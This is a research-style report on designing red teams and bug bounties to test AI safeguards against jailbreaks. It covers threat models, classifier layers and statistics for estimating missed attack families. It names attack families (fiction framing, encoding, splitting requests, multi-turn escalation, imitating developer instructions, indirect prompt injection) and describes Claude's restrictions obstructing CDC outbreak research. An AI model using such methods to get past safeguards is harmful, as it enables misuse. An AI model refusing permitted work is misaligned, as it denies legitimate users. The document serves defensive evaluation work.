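# Designing Red Teams and Bug Bounties to Test AI Safeguards Against Jailbreaks

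## What safeguards are tested for, and against whom

Companies that build large language models let the public use them through websites and programming interfaces. A model that helps a student with a chemistry problem may also be able to help someone make a weapon, so developers add safeguards, which are technical measures meant to stop users from getting harmful help. A jailbreak is a way of using the model that gets past these safeguards, usually a specially worded or structured prompt. No safeguards yet rule out jailbreaks. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, acknowledged in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* that no AI system on the market had perfectly robust defences.

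Developers find out how good their safeguards are largely by having people attack them. Some form a red team, which the developer rewards for getting past the safeguards and showing how. Others take part in a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for each qualifying jailbreak they report.

### Universal jailbreaks

Many jailbreaks work on some requests and fail on others. A universal jailbreak is one reusable method that gets past the safeguards on all or nearly all harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, explain why this kind worries developers most. People without training cannot check scientific claims for themselves, so they need a method that reliably produces accurate answers. They also need help at many different points, so the method has to work on the vast majority of their questions. And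 the answers must be detailed and specific, because general knowledge will not carry anyone through a technical procedure. A universal jailbreak meets all of these needs and in effect gives its user an unsafeguarded model, meaning the same model with the safeguards removed. (Developers build such models on purpose for testing. Anthropic uses them to measure the worst that could happen if someone stole a model or had a highly effective jailbreak for it.)

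This reasoning rests on accounts from specialists whom Anthropic consulted for *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), who said that making weapons takes knowledge and skill, often fails, and frequently has one or more bottleneck steps. In their view, most of the danger from AI comes from repeated help over a long time. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), a person would need to make dozens of queries over weeks, if not months. A jailbreak that extracts only the formula of a known nerve agent matters little on this view, and Anthropic does not design its safeguards to block such commonly available facts.

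The claim could be wrong, and Anthropic admits some uncertainty about it. A non-expert might get a workable plan from a model in a short session and then spend months carrying it out alone. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) leaves a related problem open. A developer needs time to notice and respond to a new jailbreak, and someone who needs only a few answers may have finished by then. The focus on universal jailbreaks therefore suits long, laboratory-style projects much better than harms that a person could do after an afternoon of questions.

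Definitions of a universal jailbreak also differ in strictness. Sharma and colleagues require success on the vast majority of queries in a domain. Clymer and colleagues require a procedure, either automatic or trivial to carry out by hand, that turns any question into an input that draws the same response as unrestricted access would. The difference matters because jailbreaks tend to make a model's answers worse. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4 while it answered a set of graduate-level science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. A method that gets poor answers to every question would pass a loose test of universality and fail a strict one. The spread between the two results also suggests that attackers can find methods that reduce answer quality less.

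### The layers of safeguards

Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer with the safeguards they expect leading companies to use. The developer first checks each user's identity, a step banks call "know your customer", which makes it hard for banned users to open new accounts. An input classifier (a separate model that sorts text into harmful and harmless) then screens each request, rejecting and logging the harmful ones. The remaining requests reach the assistant, which the developer has trained to refuse requests that might aid large-scale harm. Finally, an output classifier checks the response together with the request and blocks the response if the exchange looks harmful. Some output classifiers run while the assistant is writing and can cut it off partway.

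Sharma and colleagues compare the arrangement to slices of Swiss cheese. Every layer has holes, but an attack must find holes that line up, and some attacks do. Anthropic's earlier output classifier screened responses without the requests behind them, and Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could exploit this by having the model disguise its answers. They replaced the input classifier with one that evaluates the whole exchange. In the earlier study, one apparent universal jailbreak turned out to depend on an engineering error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (word fragments) after the classifier had flagged the output. Testers who attack only the classifier, rather than the assembled product, would miss this kind of fault.

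A red-team result means little without the refusal rate of the system tested, because a developer can make a classifier harder to beat by having it block more, including legitimate requests. The prototype that held out in Sharma and colleagues' main red-teaming exercise refused far more than later versions did. Their improved version added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on ordinary traffic and 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The newest system of Cunningham and colleagues flags only 0.05% of traffic.

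Other safeguards act over days or weeks:

- Monitoring. Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers over past traffic. They work too slowly to stop an answer, but they can reveal that someone is using a jailbreak.
- Bans. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user, then bans the account. Staff review the worst cases and report them to the authorities.
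- Patching. The same developer adds newly discovered jailbreaks to its training data and updates its models every 24 hours. Anthropic aims to reinforce its classifiers within days to weeks, depending on the threat.

With these slower measures in place, someone who needs two hundred tries to find a jailbreak may lose several accounts because of the failed attempts, and the jailbreak may stop working soon after they find it.

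Almost all of this assumes that the developer runs the model on computers it controls. Anyone who can download a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can run it without the classifiers and retrain it to stop refusing. Anthropic acknowledges that a model might be unable to meet its red-teaming requirement if the company released the weights or let untrusted users retrain the model without moderation.

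### The novice misuser

A safeguard that stops a curious teenager may not stop a chemist, so testers need to specify the adversary. Clymer and colleagues choose the novice misuser, an individual with little or no experience in the dangerous field and less than $30,000 to spend. They count an effort as an attempt only if the person spends more than two weeks on it. Anthropic assumes a slightly more skilled adversary, an individual or group with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering.

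The reason to plan for the weakest opponent is uplift, the increase in expected harm that the AI system causes compared with the same world without it. An experienced weapons scientist already has much of what the model could supply, and a state can hire such people, so access to a jailbroken model changes comparatively little for either. A novice might use the model in place of the missing expertise, and Sharma and colleagues note that several threat analyses treat this as a core route from AI to real-world harm.

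Anthropic applies the same reasoning to states in its rules against the theft of model weights, but not in its rules on jailbreaks. The weight-theft rules exclude state programmes that specifically target the company, because Anthropic expects further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. That expectation applies to a particular level of capability. If a model were good enough to speed up trained specialists as well, a test built around novices would miss part of the risk.

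A novice with pathogens or nerve agents may still be experienced with jailbreaks, or may use one that someone else found. Anthropic considers the most important threat to be a person who uses a highly effective universal jailbreak that someone more skilled has posted on the public internet. The company also considers jailbreaks sold on black markets and access keys stolen from customers it has exempted from the classifiers, though it thinks both are less likely.

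### Effort as the measure

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has examined. Testing only whether a jailbreak exists would therefore not have distinguished between these systems, but the effort needed to find one varies greatly. AISI reports a 40-fold increase in the expert time needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse between two models released six months apart. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this increase as a rise from minutes to several hours.

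Such figures apply only to the domain tested. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Companies had concentrated their work on a narrow set of requests, so a model that is hard to misuse for weapons can still produce toxic text after a few minutes of effort.

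Anthropic's public challenge on an earlier set of classifiers gives a sense of how much effort skilled attackers need. Participants had to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question and only four answered all eight. Those four each needed an estimated 33 hours or more, with a mean of 50. The company cautions that the classifiers it later deployed are smaller and refuse fewer legitimate requests, so they might be easier to beat.

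Misusers have limited time, so it matters how long safeguards take to evade. Clymer and colleagues point out that a model is of no use to a misuser if getting past its safeguards takes longer than its answers would save. They record each tester's effort as an evasion curve, which shows how many harmful requests the tester has got the model to fulfill after a given time spent getting past safeguards. A curve that stays low for many hours indicates strong safeguards. The curves from all the testers are then used together in a model of the risk.

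Someone who reuses a universal jailbreak can skip the hours spent finding it, but reuse still takes some work. In the challenge, even people who had answered seven questions needed at least three more hours of active work for the eighth, and they had feedback from an automatic grader, which a novice misuser would lack. Still, a method that took 50 hours to find could reach thousands of people in a day. To limit that spread, the developer depends on noticing the jailbreak and patching it. Anthropic expects that highly effective public jailbreaks for its protected models will be available on one day in five to ten, or less often, a forecast that red-team hours alone cannot confirm.

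Anthropic and Clymer and colleagues disagree about how far to quantify the risk. Anthropic holds that nobody can yet make confident quantitative statements about the risk of catastrophe by this route, and it sets a qualitative goal of putting significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm. Clymer and colleagues favor a numerical estimate. They concede that the inputs to their risk model are highly uncertain, but think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. Both approaches need the same evidence about effort. An advantage of the numerical approach is that a developer can decide in advance what result would stop a release. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents such thresholds as the way to make deployment decisions transparent.

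### Where red teams and bounties enter

In February 2025 AISI set out a process for judging safeguards. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* asks a developer to take five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, against which actors and on what assumptions. A usage policy that forbids malicious cyber attacks, for instance, becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying them out with the model.
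2. List the safeguards. AISI distinguishes those that keep people from harmful behaviour once they can use the system, those that keep them off the system, and those that keep the other safeguards effective over time.
3. Gather and document evidence that the safeguards work.
4. Plan regular reassessment, since new jailbreaks can undo an earlier result.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements and will go on meeting them.

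Red teaming is part of the third step, alongside tests on existing datasets and automated attacks. AISI wants outsiders either to gather the evidence at this step, as a red-teaming firm or bounty platform would, or to assess what the developer has gathered. The other tests are not enough, because people invent attacks that no dataset contains. Before release, for example, Anthropic ran known jailbreak techniques against 25 harmful biology questions, and its classifiers blocked 99.7% of the attempts. Its bounty and other red teaming still found several methods that could extract relevant information, although most of them gave badly degraded answers.

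The fourth step continues after release, and a bounty suits it well because it can stay open for as long as the model is in use. Clymer and colleagues also include a bounty in their second step as a safeguard in its own right, because the developer can patch the jailbreaks it pays for.

Red teams and bug bounties differ in who takes part and what the developer pays for. With a red team, the developer picks the members, sets their tasks and pays for their time, so it knows how much skill and effort went into a result, including a failure to find anything. Bounty participants choose to take part and are paid only for results. This attracts people the developer would not have thought to hire, but leaves it less sure how hard anyone tried. In practice the two forms overlap. Anthropic's bounty, for example, takes participants by invitation or application and gives them a fixed set of test questions.

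## Choosing red teamers at least as skilled as novice misusers

To estimate how long a novice misuser would need to get past a developer's safeguards, Clymer and colleagues recommend hiring experts rather than novices as red teamers. They reason that people with a record of evading safeguards will succeed at least as quickly as a novice, so the time the experts take is a lower bound on the time a novice would need.

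### The upper-bound argument

Clymer and colleagues make this point within a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system's risk is below a stated level. They claim that members of the red team are more competent on average than individual novice misusers, have comparable resources and have good reasons to try hard. Such a team should produce a conservative estimate, meaning one that errs towards overstating the risk. The argument needs five premises:

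1. Contractors evade safeguards better than novices do. The developer hires them for their technical skill and credentials in this work.
2. Contractors try as hard as a misuser would, which depends largely on how the developer pays them.
3. Contractors have at least as much information, access and money as a novice.
4. The developer has not tuned the safeguards to its own contractors. If it trained its classifiers on their attempts, their favourite methods would stop working while other people's might not. The developer therefore uses these attempts only for the routine patching that would also go on after release.
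5. Novices cannot make up for their lack of skill by borrowing someone else's.

Experts' results give an upper bound on novices' success only if, for any given amount of time, an expert is at least as likely as a novice to have succeeded. Being more skilled on average doesn't guarantee this. Suppose every expert needs between 40 and 60 hours to find a working jailbreak, while 99 novices in 100 never find one and the other stumbles on one in five hours. The experts are far better on average, but a test that relied on them would miss the novice who succeeds in five hours.

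People vary a lot in how well they attack models. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) estimated each crowdworker's effectiveness and found that some were particularly effective and others were not. A large population of novices probably includes a few with unusual talent. A developer can allow for them by looking at its fastest contractors as well as the average one, and by hiring people who attack in different ways. Results in open contests such as Anthropic's public challenge, which very few participants finished, are probably better evidence of skill than a job title.

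Using experts to set an upper bound on novice skill also helps only when the experts fail. If they fail for weeks, the developer has good evidence that novices would fail too, but if they succeed in an hour, the developer can't tell whether a novice would need an hour or a month.

### Jailbreaking skill and knowledge of the field

Evading safeguards and knowing the dangerous field are different skills. A good jailbreaker can get an answer from a model that would normally refuse. A virologist knows which questions to ask and can spot a wrong answer. Field knowledge may help with evasion too, because a specialist can word a request like ordinary research or split it into parts that look harmless. There are four combinations of these skills, and testers with each combination would misstate a novice's ability differently:

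| Tester | How the result compares with a novice misuser's ability |
|---|---|
| Neither skill | About right for a typical novice working alone. Too low for one who is unusually talented or persistent, or who has someone else's jailbreak. |
| Jailbreaking skill only | Too high for getting past safeguards. About right for knowing what to ask and judging the answers. |
| Field knowledge only | Too high for knowing what to ask and judging the answers. Too low for getting past safeguards if the novice has or borrows jailbreaking skill. The net error could go either way. |
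| Both skills | Too high on both counts. This gives the safest upper bound and the most false alarms. |

Clymer and colleagues hire contractors for jailbreaking skill rather than field knowledge. Specialists in the threat write the harmful requests, and contractors submit the parts of the model's output they think answer each one. A grading function scores each submission between 0 and 1, and contractors can try again without penalty up to once every five minutes. A real novice would get no score and could lose weeks to a wrong answer. The scores in effect give contractors some field knowledge, which makes the estimate more conservative.

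They also consider penalising wrong submissions heavily. This comes closer to a novice's situation, but it works only while testers do not know the answers. In a long evaluation the same requests will recur, and if the developer uses harmless stand-ins for the dangerous questions, testers may find the answers online. Alternatively, the developer could give every tester the correct answers at the start and forbid them from giving the model an answer to repeat. Of the three designs, this one overstates a novice's ability the most, because testers would always know when the model was wrong, but it no longer matters which testers already knew the answers.

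Field specialists also work as testers. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), relaying New York Times reporting, describes a small group of biosecurity experts who consult for AI companies. One of them, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, said a chatbot had answered questions he had not thought to ask. A specialist can recognise how serious such an answer is, which a jailbreaker without field knowledge might miss. If Relman's experience is typical, not knowing what to ask hinders a novice less than one would expect. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic responded that the outputs reflect publicly available information and do not enable real-world harm.

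Without specialists, a developer may not know whether an attack succeeded. Some of Ganguli and colleagues' crowdworkers asked for instructions that only someone who knew about weapons or chemistry could have checked. Reviewers also disagreed about more familiar harms. When three of them re-rated a sample of 1,000 attacks, their agreement with one another and with the original attackers was low, at 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement.

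Some misusers may have training in the relevant field. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Five cases are too few to show how common such users are. But testing with a red team chosen to outperform novices doesn't show the most a trained biologist could do, so a developer worried about misuse by biologists would need testers skilled in both jailbreaking and biology.

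### How well ordinary people get past safeguards

Most of the evidence on ordinary people comes from older models, or from requests that developers guard less closely than those about weapons. Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic asked 324 American crowdworkers to make several language models behave badly and collected 38,961 attacks. The crowdworkers considered about 35% of their attacks successful, but some of the models had little or no safety training. About 15% of the crowdworkers produced 80% of the attacks. In informal tests, Anthropic's staff found successful kinds of attack that do not appear in the crowdworkers' data, including asking the model to play a malevolent character. This supports the view that experienced people find more.

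*Don't Listen To Me* (Yu, Liu et al., 2024) compared novices and experts at jailbreaking. The participants were 92 people who had used ChatGPT. The 46 who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking at five or less out of ten counted as novices, and the rest as experts. Everyone tried to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story, with as many attempts as they liked. Of the novices, 39 began by asking for the story directly, compared with 11 of the experts, and all of these direct requests failed. Experts obtained detailed stories more often, and some novices never succeeded.

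The difference between the groups supports hiring experts, though self-rated expertise is a rough measure. But many novices did succeed, and their prompts were more varied than the experts', possibly because they had seen fewer examples to copy. One approach novices came up with, presenting the request as a way to protect people, worked at least once for everyone who used it. An expert team could therefore be faster on average and still miss something a beginner would try. Because the study used one request and one fairly weak model, it cannot show how many novices would find a universal jailbreak against several layers of safeguards.

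In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices questions from eight sets of biosecurity-related tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without science backgrounds alternated between working with AI models and working with only the internet. The other 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, each worked under one condition. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, or about 3.4-fold. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a 4.16-fold gain (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure appears to be an odds ratio.

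They also report that 89.6% of participants with AI access had little difficulty obtaining dual-use information (information with both beneficial and harmful uses) despite the safeguards. This measurement is weak. Participants wrote notes after each task, and a language model labelled the notes. It found signs of trouble with safeguards in 10.4% of cases, and the researchers counted the rest as showing no difficulty. The suggested topics for the notes did not include safeguards, so participants who quickly worked around a refusal may not have mentioned it. The labels also look unreliable, because they record refusals by AI models for 24.7% of participants with access but also for 22.1% of the control group, who were not allowed to use the models.

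The study is also an imperfect test of novice jailbreakers. Some participants had experience evaluating models and writing prompts, and Zhang and colleagues say the range extended to expert red teamers. The tasks were benchmark questions, many of which a legitimate biologist might ask. Only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released under stricter protections than its earlier models. Still, the results show that people without biology training can get a lot of useful biological information from AI models with little apparent resistance.

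Another of their findings suggests that novices use models poorly. AI models working alone scored 49.2% on a molecular biology test, while novices with access to models scored 25.3%. A novice who gets past the safeguards may therefore gain less than a skilled tester would from the same access.

Ordinary users also sometimes get harmful answers from chatbots. Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, citing a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that hundreds of people began asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after OpenAI upgraded the model in summer 2025. Biology and terrorism experts who examined some of the conversations judged parts of the information dangerously accurate, and OpenAI banned accounts. Comparing these users with a red team would also require knowing how many the model refused and how long the successful ones spent getting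 around it.

The same investigation, published in July 2026, covers tests by the technology company Cisco. Its researchers got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns by gradually steering the discussion towards biological weapons. They were security professionals, so their success gives only an upper bound on what novices could do and doesn't show whether novices would succeed. Getting some dangerous answers is also easier than finding a universal jailbreak.

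The headline of Constantin's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (2026) gives a success rate of 88% for these tests. That figure appears to come from an earlier Cisco study of general harms, described in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). Cisco tried nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks on 15 models. The attacks succeeded 88% of the time against one configuration of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and 11% to 16% of the time against the Claude models.

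### Why not recruit novices?

The number of novices needed to detect rare successes is a bigger obstacle than their wages. If ten novices try and all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. If thirty try and all fail, it could be almost 10%. Zhang and colleagues paid participants $28 or $50 an hour. At the lower rate, 100 people working two forty-hour weeks would cost $224,000, which a large developer could afford.

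Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm. They recommend studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, and they find that most existing studies fall well short. Researchers can also misjudge what novices can do. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), an eight-week laboratory trial, the procedures were considerably harder for novices than expert advice and pilot tests had suggested. The trial may therefore have been too small to detect the effect of AI help, and the researchers caution that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate.

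Ethical concerns limit what a developer can ask novices to do. In a realistic test, novices would extract instructions for weapons, and would then know both the instructions and a way to get more. Researchers can use harmless proxy tasks instead, as Vaccaro and colleagues advise, but performance on a proxy does not always predict performance on the real task. Testing with experts also risks spreading dangerous knowledge, although a developer can vet a few expert contractors more thoroughly than a large group of novices.

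Recruited novices also lack a misuser's motivation. Yu and colleagues gave each participant a $15 gift card and let them stop whenever they wanted. Ganguli and colleagues paid most of their crowdworkers by the task, and some reused a single template, changing a word or two each time. Someone who has decided to spend months on a weapon would probably be more persistent, so tests with paid novices are likely to overstate how strong safeguards are.

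Finally, the results go out of date. Vaccaro and colleagues note that large human studies can take months while models advance from week to week. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 halfway through Zhang and colleagues' data collection, and the results they published in February 2026 described models from mid-2025. A standing team of experts can test a new model as soon as it is ready.

A small group of novices could still be useful if they worked on the same requests as the experts, with the same safeguards and grader. The gap between their times would show how conservative the upper bound is, and the novices might try things that the experts had overlooked. They would be most useful after an expert had succeeded. If some novices also succeeded within hours, the developer would know that novices could get past the safeguards too. If they all failed, the developer would learn much less, because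 the group was small and poorly motivated. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly suggest predicting a new model's effect from its benchmark scores and keeping human trials for spot checks and worrying cases.

### Borrowed skill

The upper bound can fail when a novice uses someone else's skill. A novice who copies a published jailbreak, buys one or gets another AI system to produce one may be faster than even very skilled contractors were.

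Published jailbreaks are easy to find. Yu and colleagues collected 448 prompts from forums, code repositories and chat groups. Most of the self-rated experts in their study imitated existing prompts to some degree, which suggests that experts differ from novices partly because they have read what other people have posted. A novice could do much of that reading in an evening.

Evidence on whether AI assistance helps people jailbreak models is mixed. In a study by Yu and colleagues, participants who were allowed to use ChatGPT did not do significantly better than the others (p = 0.116, with 46 people in each group). But the researchers then built a system that used a language model to repeatedly rewrite failed prompts, and it turned 729 of 766 into successful jailbreaks. The target models were much weaker than today's, but a novice with a copy of the system would have needed little skill because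 the system supplied most of it.

Clymer and colleagues respond by giving the red team the same outside help a novice could get. Their contractors may use the internet, other AI models, social media, black markets, crowdworkers and a cash budget. An expert should do at least as well as a novice who has the same jailbreak or AI assistant. The testing continues after release, when people are more likely to share jailbreaks for that particular system. The developer also buys jailbreaks on black markets if the price falls below what a novice might conceivably pay.

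This fixes the argument only for jailbreaks and tools that the contractors can find and choose to use. A method might circulate in a private group they cannot join, or a more capable AI assistant might come out after the test. Contractors who prefer their own methods may also not look for other people's. Before release, few existing jailbreaks or tools may work on the new system, so a good result at that stage is weak evidence that the safeguards will stop a novice who waits for someone else to publish a jailbreak.

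### False alarms

Hiring red teamers far more skilled than novices can also make safeguards look weaker than they are in practice. An elite team might defeat a system that would stop almost every real novice. The developer might then delay a useful model or tighten its classifiers until they block legitimate work. Digital Trends reports that Claude's restrictions interfered with the work of researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

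A developer that makes several conservative choices at once underestimates its safeguards even more. Suppose the contractors are five times as fast as a novice, instant feedback from the grader doubles their speed, and being free to start with the easiest requests doubles it again. If these effects multiply, safeguards that would delay a novice for 200 hours would appear to last only ten.

Clymer and colleagues accept much of this objection. They warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily, and they leave the design of reliable, less conservative tests to future work. They also describe ways to make the estimate less conservative with more effort. A developer could penalise wrong submissions or give testers the requests in the order a novice would need them. It could also study how many answers a novice could use each day, rather than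 assuming a high number throughout, as the main safety case does.

All these changes make the task more like a novice's while keeping the experts. This is probably a better way to reduce false alarms than hiring a weaker team, which could miss what a talented novice would find. An expert's success is also less likely to be a false alarm if jailbreaks spread easily, because novices may soon use the same method.

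## Covering many kinds of attack

Skilled testers can all miss the same weakness if they attack in similar ways. People who read the same forums or worked at the same firm will probably start with the same few ideas. When a safeguard blocks those ideas, the whole team fails and the safeguard looks strong, even though a less skilled tester with a different idea might have got through.

A developer needs to know which attack families its red team has tried. An attack family is a group of jailbreaks that use the same general approach. Some jailbreaks present a harmful request as fiction, some disguise its wording with a code or an uncommon language, and some split it into parts that look harmless. Others build up to the request over a long conversation or imitate instructions from the developer.

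### The chance of trying the right family

Suppose these are the only five families and a safeguard is weak against just one of them. Ten testers each pick a family at random. Each has a 0.8 chance of missing that family, so the chance that all ten miss it is 0.8^10, or about 11%. The chance that at least one tester picks it is therefore about 89%.

Suppose the ten testers have similar training, and each has only a 2% chance of picking that family. The chance that at least one of them tries it is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. It would take about 110 testers like these to match the ten who choose at random. Replacing two of the ten with people who choose at random raises the chance to about 46%.

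Even 18% is an overestimate, because the calculation assumes that the testers choose independently. If they think so alike that either all of them try the family or none does, ten testers have the same 2% chance of trying it as one tester.

A tester who tries the right family of attacks may still fail. The chance of finding the weakness is the chance of picking the right family multiplied by the chance of succeeding with it. If testers who choose at random succeed with the right family only one time in ten, each has a 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% chance, and the team of ten has an 18% chance, the same as a team of similar experts who succeed every time they try that family. Variety can make up for a lot of missing skill, but a developer would do best to hire experts who differ from one another.

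### A contest with 1.8 million attacks

The simplest way to get many different testers is to let anyone take part. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest held from 8 March to 6 April 2025 by Gray Swan AI, a company that hosts public red-teaming competitions. AISI and several AI developers sponsored it. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes, making about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models.

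The models acted as agents, meaning they could use tools as well as answer questions. In one of the 44 scenarios, the agent was a medical clerk, and participants had to make it reveal another patient's records. The organisers hid the models' names and added new scenarios each week. They gave prizes for the number of successes, speed and being the first to break a model. Automated judges scored the attempts, and experts from AISI could settle appeals.

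More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. The paper reports an overall success rate of 12.7% because it divides successes by user sessions, which can contain many attempts. Neither rate is a good measure of what a persistent attacker can do, since participants got every model to misbehave in every way they tested.

Participants succeeded in 5.7% of sessions when they attacked through the chat and in 27.1% when they used indirect prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. Only the chat attacks resemble how someone would try to get forbidden help. The scenarios also involved harms such as leaked records, scams and forbidden purchases, so the rates do not apply to safeguards against weapons misuse.

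The contest is more informative about how far attacks transfer between models. The organisers selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. One attempt was enough to make a model break the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and ten attempts were enough in nearly all scenarios for most models. Attacks that worked on the more robust models usually worked on the weaker ones too, and models from the same company tended to share weaknesses. One template, with only the harmful task changed each time, worked in 58% of scenarios on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

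In a later Gray Swan contest, attacks transferred mostly from more robust models to less robust ones. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 people on 13 models. Participants usually had to make the agent do harm and also hide the attack from the user. The success rate ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 44 selected attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, but none of the selected attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

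A developer with strong safeguards cannot learn much from a library of jailbreaks for weaker models, so its testers need to attack its own system. Jailbreaks for a competitor's strongest model are worth trying immediately. Dziemian and colleagues asked companies to switch off classifiers and similar filters, so their results apply only to the models themselves and would probably differ for a fully protected product.

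### Estimating what the team has missed

A red team that has found many jailbreaks can use them to estimate how much it has missed. The method is the Good–Turing rule, which Alan Turing and Irving J. Good developed during their codebreaking work at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. The developer sorts the successful attacks into families and counts the families with exactly one success. The chance that the next success will belong to an unseen family is then approximately:

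(families seen once) / (total successes)

If a team has 200 successes and six families appear only once, the estimate is 6/200, or 3%.

This works because a success removed at random from the 200 has a six in 200 chance of being one of the six. If it is, the other 199 contain no example of its family, so it would have counted as new. The next success has about the same chance of being new, provided that it comes from the same source as the others.

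The 3% applies to each successful attack, so the chance of encountering an unseen family grows with the number of successes. If the true figure is 3%, the chance that at least one of the next 50 successes comes from an unseen family is 1 − 0.97^50, or about 78%. Many more people will attack the system after release, so they may find the missing family quickly.

The estimate is also rough. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the rule's worst-case mean squared error is about 0.61 divided by the number of successes. With 200 successes, the typical error in the worst case is about 5.5 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate itself. The error will often be smaller in practice, but a developer should not treat 3% as clearly different from 1% or 6%.

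Software testers use the same rule when they have found no faults. In *STADS* (2018), Böhme compares testing a program to an ecologist's search for new species. Each kind of program behaviour is a species, and any fault would be a species not yet seen. The chance that the next test reveals a fault therefore cannot exceed the chance that it reveals a new species, which the Good–Turing rule estimates.

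A red team with no successes could try this by sorting its failed attempts into families. If it had made 5,000 attempts and ten families appeared only once each, the estimate would be 0.2%. This figure would show only how thoroughly the team had explored its own ideas. It would not be a safe upper limit on the chance of a jailbreak, because a family that has failed fifty times may succeed with better wording, and models do not always respond in the same way. Dziemian and colleagues found that successful attacks often failed when rerun on the same model.

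### Why red teams are a poor statistical sample

The Good–Turing rule assumes that the successes are a random sample from a fixed source. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) gives this as the most common formulation of the problem. Red teams break this assumption in several ways, most of which make the estimate too low.

The most serious problem is that the testers may not resemble the people who will attack the system later. If the ten similar testers in the earlier example never try the weak family but find 200 faults in other families, each with several successes, the rule gives an estimate of zero. This is a reasonable forecast of what the same people would find next, but an attacker with different habits could still get through. Böhme's result has the same limit because it covers only errors within the search space of the program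 that generates the tests.

Testers also repeat attacks that work. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, one person submitted all 63 attacks in the largest group of near-identical successes, which covered 21 scenarios and nine models. Suppose 100 of a red team's 200 successes are copies of one template from a family that other testers also found. Counting the copies as one success leaves 101 successes and raises the estimate from 3% to about 6%. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates but kept variations on a single strategy, because it was unclear how best to remove them.

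The estimate also depends on how broad the labels are. Dziemian and colleagues had a language model describe the strategies in each submission, which produced more than 150,000 descriptions. They grouped these into nearly 1,000 clusters, then into 27 strategies. With thousands of successes and only 27 labels, probably no strategy would appear just once, so the estimate would be zero. Narrower labels would leave more strategies with a single example and raise the estimate. Attempts used about four strategies on average, so a developer also has to decide whether a new combination of known strategies counts as new.

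A developer can reduce these problems by fixing the list of families before the test, counting each tester's variations on a template once, and reporting the estimate at more than one level of detail. It can also apply the rule to each tester or group separately. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) describes a similar algorithm, which estimates at each step how likely each of several sources of suggestions is to supply something new. A developer could use such estimates to give more hours to the testers who are still finding new families, even if others are finding more jailbreaks.

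### Ways to get variety, and what they cost

Recruiting people with different backgrounds and languages makes it more likely that someone will try an unusual attack. Clymer and colleagues recommend a diverse team for this reason and suggest a bug bounty for more variety, but they do not say how to measure whether the team is diverse enough. The developer has to pay for a wider search, more vetting, and graders who can judge answers in every language the testers use. Some recruits will also find fewer jailbreaks per hour. Clymer and colleagues propose dropping contractors who perform much worse than the rest, but this conflicts with keeping the team diverse, because one of those contractors may be the only person working on a difficult family of attacks. Before letting a contractor go, a developer could look at what the person has tried as well as their score.

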